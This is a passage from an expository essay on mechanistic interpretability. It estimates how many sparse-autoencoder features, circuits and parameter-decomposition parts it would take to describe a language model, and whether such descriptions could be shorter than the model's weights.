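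Adding up the features in every layer gives large totals. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 425,984 features in a small Gemma model by multiplying 16,384 features per layer by 26 layers. The dictionaries in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) have at most about 65,000 features each, so the millions in the title must come from adding up many dictionaries. The same method gives 49 million features for the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 62 layers and a dictionary of 262,144 features at each of three points per layer.

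These totals count many concepts more than once. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge at one layer is probably still there at the next. When McDougall and colleagues combined dictionaries from several layers, they found features at different layers with roughly the same meaning and had to devise a way to skip the duplicates.

### The frequency rule

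Whether a borough gets a feature depends mostly on how often people write about it. Templeton and colleagues checked between 100 and 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each word occurred in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own feature was similar in all four categories, slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, a concept needs to occur about once in 12 million tokens to have that even chance.

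A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would then need a dictionary with about a billion live features. The number of features in a model therefore depends on the rarest concept we want to cover. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which could include concepts much rarer than one in a billion.

| Rarest concept covered | Occurrences in 15.5 trillion tokens | Live features needed |
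|---|---|---|
| Once in a million tokens | 15.5 million | 1 million |
| Once in 12 million tokens | 1.3 million | 12 million |
| Once in a billion tokens | 15,500 | 1 billion |
| Once in 15.5 billion tokens | 1,000 | 15.5 billion |
| Once in 155 billion tokens | 100 | 155 billion |

The last row is not absurdly strict. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored invented biographies that each appeared only 100 times in training, so a frontier model may well have learned facts that appear that rarely. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggests a similar range, without such a calculation, saying that a full map of a frontier model might take "billions or trillions of features".

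The rule comes from three dictionaries with at most 12 million live features, and the table extends it more than ten-thousandfold. Word counts are also a crude measure of how often a concept comes up, since "lead" usually doesn't refer to the metal and a text can discuss a city without naming it. Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionaries on text much like the model's own training data, so they could not tell whether a rare concept lacks a feature because it was rare in the model's training data or because it was rare in the dictionaries' training data.

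A missing feature also doesn't mean the model lacks the concept. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for New York state would together identify New York City. In principle, five on-or-off features could distinguish all 32 London boroughs, because 2⁵ = 32. A dictionary with a separate feature for each borough is easier to read but needs 32 entries for the same information.

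Training a dictionary with a billion features would be a large project. GPT-4's dictionary used about 2,400 tokens per feature, and at that ratio a billion features would need 2.4 trillion tokens. At Goodfire's 11 kilobytes per token, the activations for one layer would fill 26 petabytes. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed grows more slowly than the number of features, which would reduce the requirement to about 0.6 trillion tokens, but they expect this saving to end at some size because there would be too few examples of each feature. Templeton and colleagues think that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model.

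### From one San Francisco feature to eleven

If a model had a definite number of features, a large enough dictionary should find them all and have entries left over. The 22 million dead features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary may be a result of how the dictionary was trained rather than such a surplus. In GPT-4's dictionary, 93% of the features stayed alive, and the main reason seems to be a better training method.

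*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison, because the model (again the Gemma model with 2 billion parameters), the layer and the number of active features per token are nearly the same throughout. As the dictionary grew from 4,096 to 16,384 and then 65,536 features, the share of live features fell from 62% to 41% and then 22% under a method called JumpReLU. Under TopK it fell only from 99.8% to 98.6% and then 90.3%. The largest TopK dictionary has about 59,000 live features, four times as many as the 14,000 or so in the largest JumpReLU dictionary, but its squared error is only 13% lower.

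A larger dictionary also divides concepts that a smaller one treats as a unit, which researchers call feature splitting. The smallest of Claude 3 Sonnet's three dictionaries has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven, including features for particular places in the city. The dictionaries have about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live features, so San Francisco's share stays at roughly one in a million. This is a single, hand-picked example, but it suggests that larger dictionaries add finer detail more than they approach a complete list.

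Some of the added features represent new concepts. The middle and largest dictionaries have a group of earthquake features in that neighbourhood, and the smallest has nothing similar there. Someone who believes there is a true number of features could therefore argue that splitting is a side effect of the training method, and that a better method would keep one San Francisco feature and use the remaining entries for new concepts.

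One attempt in this direction is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which McDougall and colleagues used for their Gemma dictionaries. During training, the first few thousand features have to reconstruct the activations on their own, as does a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes the features in the small groups as coarse and widely reused, and those in the large groups as more specific. This method keeps general concepts from disappearing as the dictionary grows, but it doesn't determine how large the dictionary should be.

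The extremes don't suggest a natural dictionary size either. A dictionary of 8,192 features, one for each entry of the vector, can reconstruct every activation perfectly if nearly all the features may be active at once. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could also be perfect with just one active feature per token, by having a separate feature for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would be a lookup table and would reveal nothing about how the model is organised.

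The two-part code offers a principled way to choose a size between these extremes, since a feature is worth adding only if it saves more bits than it takes to write down. Writing down a direction with 8,192 entries at 16 bits each takes 131,072 bits. If the feature saves 100 bits in describing the activations each time it is active, it has to be active about 1,300 times to make up for that. This takes 1.3 billion tokens of text for a concept that comes up once in a million tokens, and 1.3 trillion for one that comes up once in a billion. The best number of features therefore grows with the amount of text being described. There may be a best number for a given text and error tolerance, but there is little sign of one for the model alone.

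### A terabyte of numbers or a few gigabytes of labels

Anthropic doesn't publish the length of Claude 3 Sonnet's vectors. If they have 8,192 entries, as in some open models with about 70 billion parameters, each feature needs 8,192 numbers for its direction and another 8,192 for its detector. The largest dictionary then has

33,554,432 × 2 × 8,192 = 550 billion numbers,

or 1.1 terabytes at 16 bits each. This is nearly eight times as many numbers as a 70-billion-parameter model contains, and it describes only one layer. Without the dead features, about 190 billion numbers remain.

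The Gemma dictionaries show the same imbalance. Google DeepMind (2025) trained more than a trillion parameters for them and stored about 110 petabytes of data, while the five Gemma models have 44 billion parameters in total. The trillion includes many versions of each dictionary, so a set with only one dictionary per layer would need far fewer parameters.

For Kimi K3, a dictionary that covers concepts occurring as rarely as once in a billion tokens would have 16 trillion numbers per layer, again assuming vectors with 8,192 entries. That is almost six times the model's parameter count. Separate dictionaries for all 93 layers would have more than 500 times as many numbers as the model has parameters.

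A dictionary can be so much larger than its model because the dictionary's numbers are highly redundant. Anyone with the model, the text, the random seed and the training code could regenerate the dictionary, just as a training recipe can regenerate a weight file. The dictionary's shortest description is therefore at most slightly longer than a description of the model and the text, however many features it has.

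A short text label takes up about one three-hundredth the space of the numbers it stands for. Templeton and colleagues used Claude models to describe features, and a typical label begins "Characters in a story or movie become aware of their fictional status". A dozen of their published labels average about 105 characters. At 100 bytes each, labels for all 34 million features would fill 3.4 gigabytes, and labels for the live ones would fill 1.2 gigabytes. With one label per line, the full list would have fewer lines than the Linux source code.

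But the labels are short because their readers already know what a story is and what it means to be fictional. To apply this label to new text, a computer would need a program that recognises such characters, and the obvious candidate is another language model. That model would count towards the size of the decoder.

Labels are also inexact. For each of several features, Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, rated how well about 1,000 passages matched the feature's label. Passages that activated the feature strongly almost always matched, but those that activated it weakly often did not. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" covers every case in which this feature is active, but also many in which it isn't.

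They tested on GPT-2 how much of a model survives when simple descriptions replace its features. For each feature, a program took up to 16 passages where the feature was active, found the shortest sequence of tokens that still triggered it, and marked the positions where any token would do. They then used these patterns to predict the strength of every feature, and GPT-2 ran the rest of its computation on the predicted values. In the best case, it predicted text better than a table that uses only the previous token, but it lost most of what the dictionary had captured. These patterns are much cruder than a sentence of English, so better descriptions would probably preserve more. The result is still a reason not to treat a gigabyte of labels as a compressed model.

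### Variables without instructions

Even perfect labels would only be a list of the program's variables. A programmer who knew the name of every variable in a chess program could not make it play without the code that calculates and uses them.

One of Claude 3 Sonnet's features is active on the names of functions that add two numbers. It is also active on a function that only calls another function that adds, but not on one that multiplies. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short function that multiplies and asked for its output with the inputs 1 and 2. The model correctly answered 2. When they fixed the addition feature at five times its maximum, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. The feature works like a variable that records which operation to perform, but neither its 16,384 numbers nor its label contains a method for adding 1 and 2.

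The same gap appears in a simpler example. The researchers gave the model the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and looked for features that made "sad" more likely than "happy" as the next word. The two most important features represented wanting to be alone and sadness. The dictionary includes both, but it doesn't show how the model gets from John's words to his mood, or from sadness to the word "sad".

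OpenAI calls finding features at one point in a model "only one step" towards interpreting it, because this leaves open how the model computes the features and what later layers do with them. In the GPT-4 test, the original layers before the dictionary produced the activations, and the original layers after it turned the reconstruction into predictions. The combined program was therefore larger than GPT-4, and it was also less accurate, so it doesn't lower the upper bound on the size of an equivalent program. It doesn't set a lower bound either, because a smaller program could produce the same text without representing these concepts as directions, or without representing some of them at all.

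To replace the weights, a program would need rules that connect the features of one layer to those of the next. With 12 million live features in each layer, two adjacent layers have 144 trillion possible connections, though most are presumably too weak to matter.

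## Circuits traced one behaviour at a time

To find the connections that matter, researchers usually pick one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and look for the parts of the model that produce it. Those parts (nodes) and the connections between them (edges) form a circuit. Nodes can be neurons, features or attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block). A circuit shows which parts affect which others, so it is closer to a program than a list of features is.

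### Removing parts to see what a behaviour needs

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia models using pairs of sentence openings. A model should give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The key to the cabinet", and a lower one after "The keys to the cabinet". The agreement gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the correct verb's probability to the incorrect verb's. If "is" gets 30% and "are" gets 1% after the singular opening, the gap is ln 30 ≈ 3.4.

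To test a set of nodes, the researchers change its activations while the model processes "The key to the cabinet". They either replace them with their averages over many sentences or swap in the values from "The keys to the cabinet". This gives two scores:

necessity = (G − G_average) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G′)

G is the normal gap for "key", G′ is the normal gap for "keys", and the other two are the gaps after each change. If G is 3.4, G′ is −3.4, and the swap lowers the gap to 0, then the nodes are 50% sufficient.

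A third score, faithfulness, comes from the opposite test, in which the researchers keep the circuit, fix the other nodes at their average values, and measure how much of the gap remains.

Testing hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one would be slow, so researchers estimate each node's effect by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the gap changes with that activation. A single backward pass through the model gives this rate for every node. Researchers then rank the nodes or edges and keep as few as they need to reach a target. The target is usually at least 80% faithfulness, according to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026). *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 85%.

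The resulting circuits can have very few parts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons give nearly perfect faithfulness on agreement in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Yao and colleagues traced the main path for agreement in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to 18 of its 131,072 neurons and one of its 128 attention heads.

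Much of the model keeps running during the tests, so these circuits are not complete programs. Arora and colleagues, for example, removed only neurons and left every attention head working as usual. A short list of parts can also contain many weights. The 18 Pythia neurons each have 2,048 input weights and 2,048 output weights, about 74,000 in all, and the head has another 2.1 million. Yao and colleagues found that the information about the subject passes through a single direction in that head, so most of the head's weights probably serve other purposes.

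The circuit can also change while the behaviour stays much the same. After 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps, the Pythia model handled 99% of the test pairs correctly, and two heads carried the information. By the end of training it handled 95% correctly, using a third head and fewer neurons. A circuit's size therefore describes one network at one point in training. It sets no lower limit on the size of a program for the behaviour, since a few lines of code and a list of plural nouns could handle the same test sentences.

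### Thirty million features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic traced circuits in a much more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, its small commercial model from October 2024. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first trained a cross-layer transcoder. Its features are rarely active, like those of a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate what the MLP blocks compute instead of reconstructing activations at one point. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

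Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features across all layers, with an average of 235 active per token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7%. The researchers used a smaller, 18-layer research model to test how well a replacement model predicts text. Its transcoder had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. The replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token in half of the test cases. All the test cases were ones the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

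To study one prompt, the researchers add the missing amounts back as error nodes and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The output then matches the original model's exactly, and each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. These contributions form an attribution graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically keeps about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges, leaving hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.

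The final size of the graph depends on how much the researchers want it to explain. Its completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that the graph includes. For a prompt that calls for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scores 0.87, one with 55 nodes scores 0.70, and one with 27 nodes scores 0.58.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, though the graph also contains a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

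The method gave researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs don't explain why the model attends to particular words. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", for example, the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although the suppression of a feature can determine the answer.

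A traced circuit for addition can be much more complicated than the shortest program. To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimates the sum on one path, works out on another that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5, and combines the two into 95. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features are prominent on such two-digit problems, and the model gets 98.6% of them right, while a 14-character Python expression gets them all right.

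A program that works for every prompt would need connections that hold in general. Ameisen and colleagues calculated such connections, but all the features share the same residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection. Many of the strongest connections were between features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Filtering the connections by how often their features are active together made many of them easier to interpret, but this filter can miss a feature that keeps another one inactive.

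The replacement model doesn't lower the upper limit on program size either. Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku's dimensions, but if it had 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries, the 30 million features would take about 2 trillion numbers to store. The program would also need the original attention blocks, and to match Haiku exactly it would need the original MLP blocks to calculate the replacement model's errors.

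### Models trained with mostly zero weights

Circuits are easier to isolate in a model with fewer connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double closing quote. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15 when all other nodes were fixed at their average values. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. The resulting circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, dense model with the same loss on its training text.

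The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing quote. Identifying one weight among a billion takes 30 bits and storing its value takes 16, so the nine edges take about 414 bits, not counting constants, which is close to the length of a line of Python.

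A second circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. A long list lowers the average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. A programmer would count the brackets instead, which works for a list of any length.

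Getting counts this small took about a day of manual work per circuit. In the bracket circuit, the researchers also removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. The omitted parts have 1,217 edges, and the six channels that were kept have 283 edges to the rest of the network. A program for the whole model would have to include or replace these edges too.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to reach the frontier. They are already hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers also trained sparse models alongside a small dense one, adding matrices that translate between their activations. Changing the quote signal in a sparse model changed which quotation mark the dense model chose, but the experiment tested only one signal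 and did not replace the dense model.

### Multiplying circuits by behaviours

Multiplying the size of a typical circuit by the number of behaviours gives a simple estimate of the size of a whole model, but it may be unreliable. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports circuit sizes for broad tasks.

| Model | Task | Nodes | Edges | Behaviour preserved |
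|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | Factual questions | 234 | 3,412 | 88% |
| Llama, 7 billion | Factual questions | 312 | 4,891 | 85% |
| Llama, 70 billion | Factual questions | 489 | 9,234 | 81% |
| Llama, 7 billion | HellaSwag | 734 | 18,456 | 74% |

The larger models' circuits preserve less of the behaviour, so the sizes would probably differ more at equal accuracy.

Suppose each behaviour needs 10,000 edges between features from a list of 30 million. Each edge takes 66 bits, with 25 to name each end and 16 for its strength. A circuit then takes 82.5 kilobytes, and if circuits share no edges, the total is that size times the number of behaviours. If instead 99% of each circuit's edges come from a shared set of 100 million, the set takes 0.8 gigabytes and each behaviour adds only 100 edges, or 825 bytes.

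| Number of behaviours | No sharing | 99% of edges shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 82.5 GB | 1.7 GB |
| 100 million | 8.25 TB | 83 GB |
| 10 billion | 825 TB | 8.25 TB |

The largest total is 500,000 times the smallest, and Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes fall in between. Since Kimi K3's file already produces all of its behaviours, some of the assumptions behind any larger total must be wrong for this model. The totals also leave out the numbers that define the features.

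Sharing saves this much only if the program doesn't have to list which shared edges each circuit uses. A real model has no such list, because the input determines which parts become active. If the program had to list each circuit's 9,900 shared edges, at 27 bits per edge, the total for 100 million behaviours would rise from 83 gigabytes to 3.4 terabytes.

The overlap between real circuits depends on the size of the parts being compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. When the parts were heads and whole MLP blocks, the circuits for two tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, which is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either. At that overlap, two circuits of equal size share 72% of their parts. When the parts were neurons, the overlap was close to zero, except between two sets of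 science questions from the same benchmark.

The high overlap for large parts is weak evidence that circuits share procedures. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Each of those blocks has about 75 million parameters, enough for many unrelated procedures. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) warns that an attention head used in several tasks may do something different in each. Even a single weight, the smallest possible part, can contribute differently to many circuits, according to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026).

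Small parts, by contrast, vary even within one task. Typically, only about 4% of the circuit for a single example consisted of neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of the task's examples. If every example needs its own circuit, the number of circuits could be closer to the number of possible prompts than to the number of tasks. But *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) found that the circuits for 200 individual facts in GPT-2 Large overlapped much more than random sets of the same size.

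The circuit found also depends on the search method. Two methods applied to the same task found circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks with an overlap of only 0.23, lower than the overlap between the circuits one of the methods found for two different tasks.

### How many behaviours there are

Researchers have no agreed list of behaviours, so there is no agreed number to multiply by. Rai and colleagues point out that a task in this research is a human concept with no formal definition, which researchers represent with a set of examples. Subject-verb agreement could count as one behaviour, as a separate behaviour for each type of sentence, or as a small part of predicting English. Gao and colleagues' 20 tasks include two versions of tracking a variable's type, one of which always uses the same variable name. Even producing a particular word may not be one behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues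 wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

If a network's skills are discrete, it may be possible to count them. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a network's knowledge and abilities come in separate units, called quanta, which it learns in order of how often they are useful. If the k-th most common skill is used with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a), the skills beyond the first n account for a share of all uses roughly proportional to 1/n^a. The loss therefore falls smoothly as a power of n, even though the network learns each skill all at once.

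In Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla formula, the exponent for how loss falls with model size is 0.34. If a is 0.34, about 500 skills account for 90% of uses, 440,000 for 99% and 385 million for 99.9%. Each tenfold cut in the uncovered share requires almost 900 times as many skills. The theory therefore gives no natural end to the list of skills. The count depends on how much error we accept, just as the number of features depends on the rarest concept we want to cover.

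The theory also can't supply the missing factor in the multiplication. In its simplest version, every skill takes the same number of parameters, c, so a model with N parameters learns N/c skills. Multiplying the number of skills by the parameters per skill gives N, the size of the existing model. A shorter program would have to store the skills more compactly than the network does, which the theory doesn't address.

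The evidence for discrete skills is mixed. Michaud and colleagues used a language model's gradients to sort its predictions into skills automatically, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly follow the expected power law. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory can accurately predict how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) notes that power laws in loss also have explanations that don't involve separate skills. The same review cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, so a list of skills that included both would count some of the machinery twice.

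### One template is not a procedure

Even a well-defined task can involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues gave models a list of objects and their boxes, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and asked which object was in a given box. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, a circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

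They compared 136 pairs of such variants across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. A circuit from one template may therefore be only one branch of a larger procedure, although some circuits generalise. Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit, for example, also worked on other types of sentence and on text from Wikipedia.

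A circuit with high faithfulness isn't necessarily a single procedure. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box questions and searched for one circuit. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as that of the circuits found for each task separately. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the combined circuit probably contained parts of two mechanisms.

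### Small errors in many circuits

Even if someone found a circuit for every behaviour and combined them all, a small error in each could add up to a large one, partly because ordinary text involves many behaviours at once. If 100 circuits each work 99% of the time and fail independently, all 100 work at once only 37% of the time.

Circuits can also disturb one another. A test of one circuit holds the rest of the model at fixed average values, but in a combined program those other parts belong to other circuits and vary with the input. If 10,000 other circuits each shift a signal by 1% of its strength in a random direction, the typical total shift is √10,000 × 1% = 100%, as large as the signal. If the shifts are all in the same direction, the total is 100 times as large as the signal.

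Gao and colleagues found that treating a signal in the quote circuit as constant raised the model's average loss on ordinary code by only 0.000026 nats per token. If 100,000 such simplifications each raised the loss by that amount and the increases added up, the loss would rise by 2.6 nats, or 3.75 bits, per token. By comparison, Kimi K3's entire loss on Unsloth's test text is 0.54 bits per token. The total increase might be smaller, because some errors cancel, or larger, because a later part can amplify an earlier error.

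Using 80% faithfulness as the cutoff makes this worse, because a part that contributes slightly to a million behaviours may fall below the cutoff for every one of them. The combined program would then leave it out, even if its total effect is large. One way to avoid this is to split the whole set of weights into parts that add up to the original, so that nothing is lost before anyone decides which parts a behaviour needs.

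## A 67-million-parameter model split into ten thousand parts

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into parts that add up to the original weights. They found about 10,000 parts, of which the model needs only 205 for an average token. But the full set of parts contains about as many numbers as the original weights.

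### Parts that add up to the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach and set three requirements. The parts must add up to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each part should be as simple as possible. If a model has learned that the sky is blue, Braun and colleagues expect a single part to hold this fact, even if that part's weights are spread over several layers. One could then subtract the part without changing the model's output on text where the fact is irrelevant.

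In their method, each part was as large as the whole network, so a thousand parts needed a thousand times as much memory. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the parts much smaller by limiting each one to a single rank-one matrix, which is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. For example, the column (1, 2) and the row (3, 4, 5) give a matrix with the rows (3, 4, 5) and (6, 8, 10). An MLP matrix in the 67-million-parameter model has 768 × 3,072 numbers, or about 2.4 million, but a rank-one matrix of the same shape can be stored as 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers.

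These rank-one parts are called subcomponents. Each one works like a simple rule: it measures how far the incoming vector points in one direction and adds a matching amount of another direction to the result. The whole matrix is

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

where v_c is the direction that subcomponent c reads, u_c is the direction it writes, and Δ is whatever the subcomponents miss.

Both 2025 methods handled only toy networks. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits all 28.3 million parameters in the 24 matrices of the model's four layers. It leaves out the other 38.6 million, which are in the table that turns tokens into vectors. The researchers made 38,912 subcomponents available, and 9,972 of them were live at the end of training, meaning that their average importance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above one in a million.

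Many of the subcomponents have a recognisable function. One responds to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". The researchers changed the direction it writes, without retraining, and the model began to complete emoticons with an "o", giving them shocked faces. They picked this example because it looked easy, and a conventional adapter trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. Another pair of subcomponents, one in a query matrix and one in a key matrix, makes the model attend to recent tokens. It is spread over several attention heads and is active on nearly every token. VPD can therefore decompose attention, which the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku left unexplained.

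### How training decides which parts a token needs

A second neural network, the importance network, looks at the original model's activations and gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, m is also 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, m equals r, so the subcomponent may stay, shrink or disappear. An importance of 0.4 allows anything from 40% to full strength.

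Training runs the model with these altered subcomponents and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the original's. In one run, the values of r are random. In another, an adversarial optimiser adjusts them step by step to maximise the divergence. Training changes the subcomponents and the importance network to reduce the divergence in both runs.

The 2025 version used only random values. Bushnaq and colleagues found that in larger models, an adversary could still find combinations that did far more damage than random ones. With thousands of subcomponents, random sampling is unlikely to find the worst combinations.

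The importance network could pass both tests by giving every subcomponent an importance of 1, since nothing could then be removed. Training therefore penalises importance, which pushes the network to minimise the number of subcomponents it marks as needed. A further penalty discourages subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs. If a subcomponent is needed on s tokens in a batch, this penalty is proportional to s × log₂(1 + s). One subcomponent needed on 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 × 9.97 = 9,970, while two needed on 500 tokens each give 2 × 500 × 8.97 = 8,970. Splitting the jobs therefore lowers the penalty, although the total number of uses is the same.

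### A lookup table that passes the easier tests

Many combinations have to be tested because it isn't enough to remove everything except the 205 subcomponents marked as needed for a token and check the output. Bushnaq and colleagues give a counterexample that would pass this simpler test. For every input in the training data, they invent a part that makes the model give the right output for that input, and mark it as needed only there. They then add one more part, never marked as needed, that makes all the parts sum to the original weights.

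Suppose the whole model is a single weight of 3 that multiplies its input, and the training data has 100 inputs. The fake decomposition has 100 parts of 3, one for each input, and a last part of −297. They add up to 3, as required. Only one part is needed for each input, because removing all the others leaves a weight of 3 and the output is still correct. But the parts are just a lookup table of the training data and reveal nothing about the model. The genuine decomposition has a single part of 3, which is needed for every input.

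The fake fails when some unneeded parts stay and others are removed. If one extra part with a weight of 3 stays, the total weight is 6 and the output doubles. If half of that part stays, the total weight is 4.5. An adversary would find such a combination immediately.

The same requirement makes it possible to combine explanations. In the fake decomposition, the part for one input and the part for another each work alone, but together they give a weight of 6, which is wrong for both. In a good decomposition, the parts that explain one input still give the right output when the parts that explain another are present. One could then explain single predictions, combine those explanations into an account of a behaviour such as closing brackets, and eventually cover the whole model. When researchers find circuits one at a time, there is no guarantee that the circuits can be combined in this way.

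The requirement also prevents the feature splitting that makes dictionaries grow. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. Each time, 6,500 to 7,000 were in use at least once in a million tokens. In transcoders for the same model, the number of live features grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. The number of live subcomponents therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the number available, although it also depends on the penalties and on the definition of "live". The main decomposition has 9,972 live subcomponents by one definition and no more than about 7,000 by the other.

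### How closely the parts match the model

The loss on new text depends on which subcomponents remain. The table's last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss (nats per token) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All 38,912, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
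| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Using only the needed subcomponents raises the loss 0.23 nats (0.33 bits) above the original model's. By the measure in the last column, this is about as good as the 10% for GPT-4's dictionary, which replaced activations at only one layer, but in a far larger model.

The adversary reveals a serious weakness. In the final evaluation, it could change only subcomponents that the importance network had marked as not fully needed, and it had to use the same values of r for all 128 test passages. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats per token after 20 search steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A program that gave all 50,277 possible tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277 = 10.8 nats. The 160- and 320-step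 searches therefore found changes to these subcomponents that make the model far worse than one that assigns equal probabilities whatever the text.

Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness, but not complete robustness. When a model has more circuits than neurons, the idle circuits slightly disturb the active ones. These disturbances are mostly random and largely cancel, but an adversary can make thousands of them add up by removing the idle circuits that push a signal down and keeping those that push it up. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study connections of this kind, which are irrelevant or harmful to a model's behaviour but can look important to someone reading the weights. A description that leaves out the idle circuits is slightly wrong but much shorter.

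The researchers are not sure how much robustness is enough. They suggest testing the combinations that people are likely to use when they study or edit a model. That is sensible for editing one behaviour, but explaining the whole model would require a huge variety of combinations, and 320 steps of search are not many. There is therefore little basis for treating the current parts as independent modules.

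### As many numbers as before

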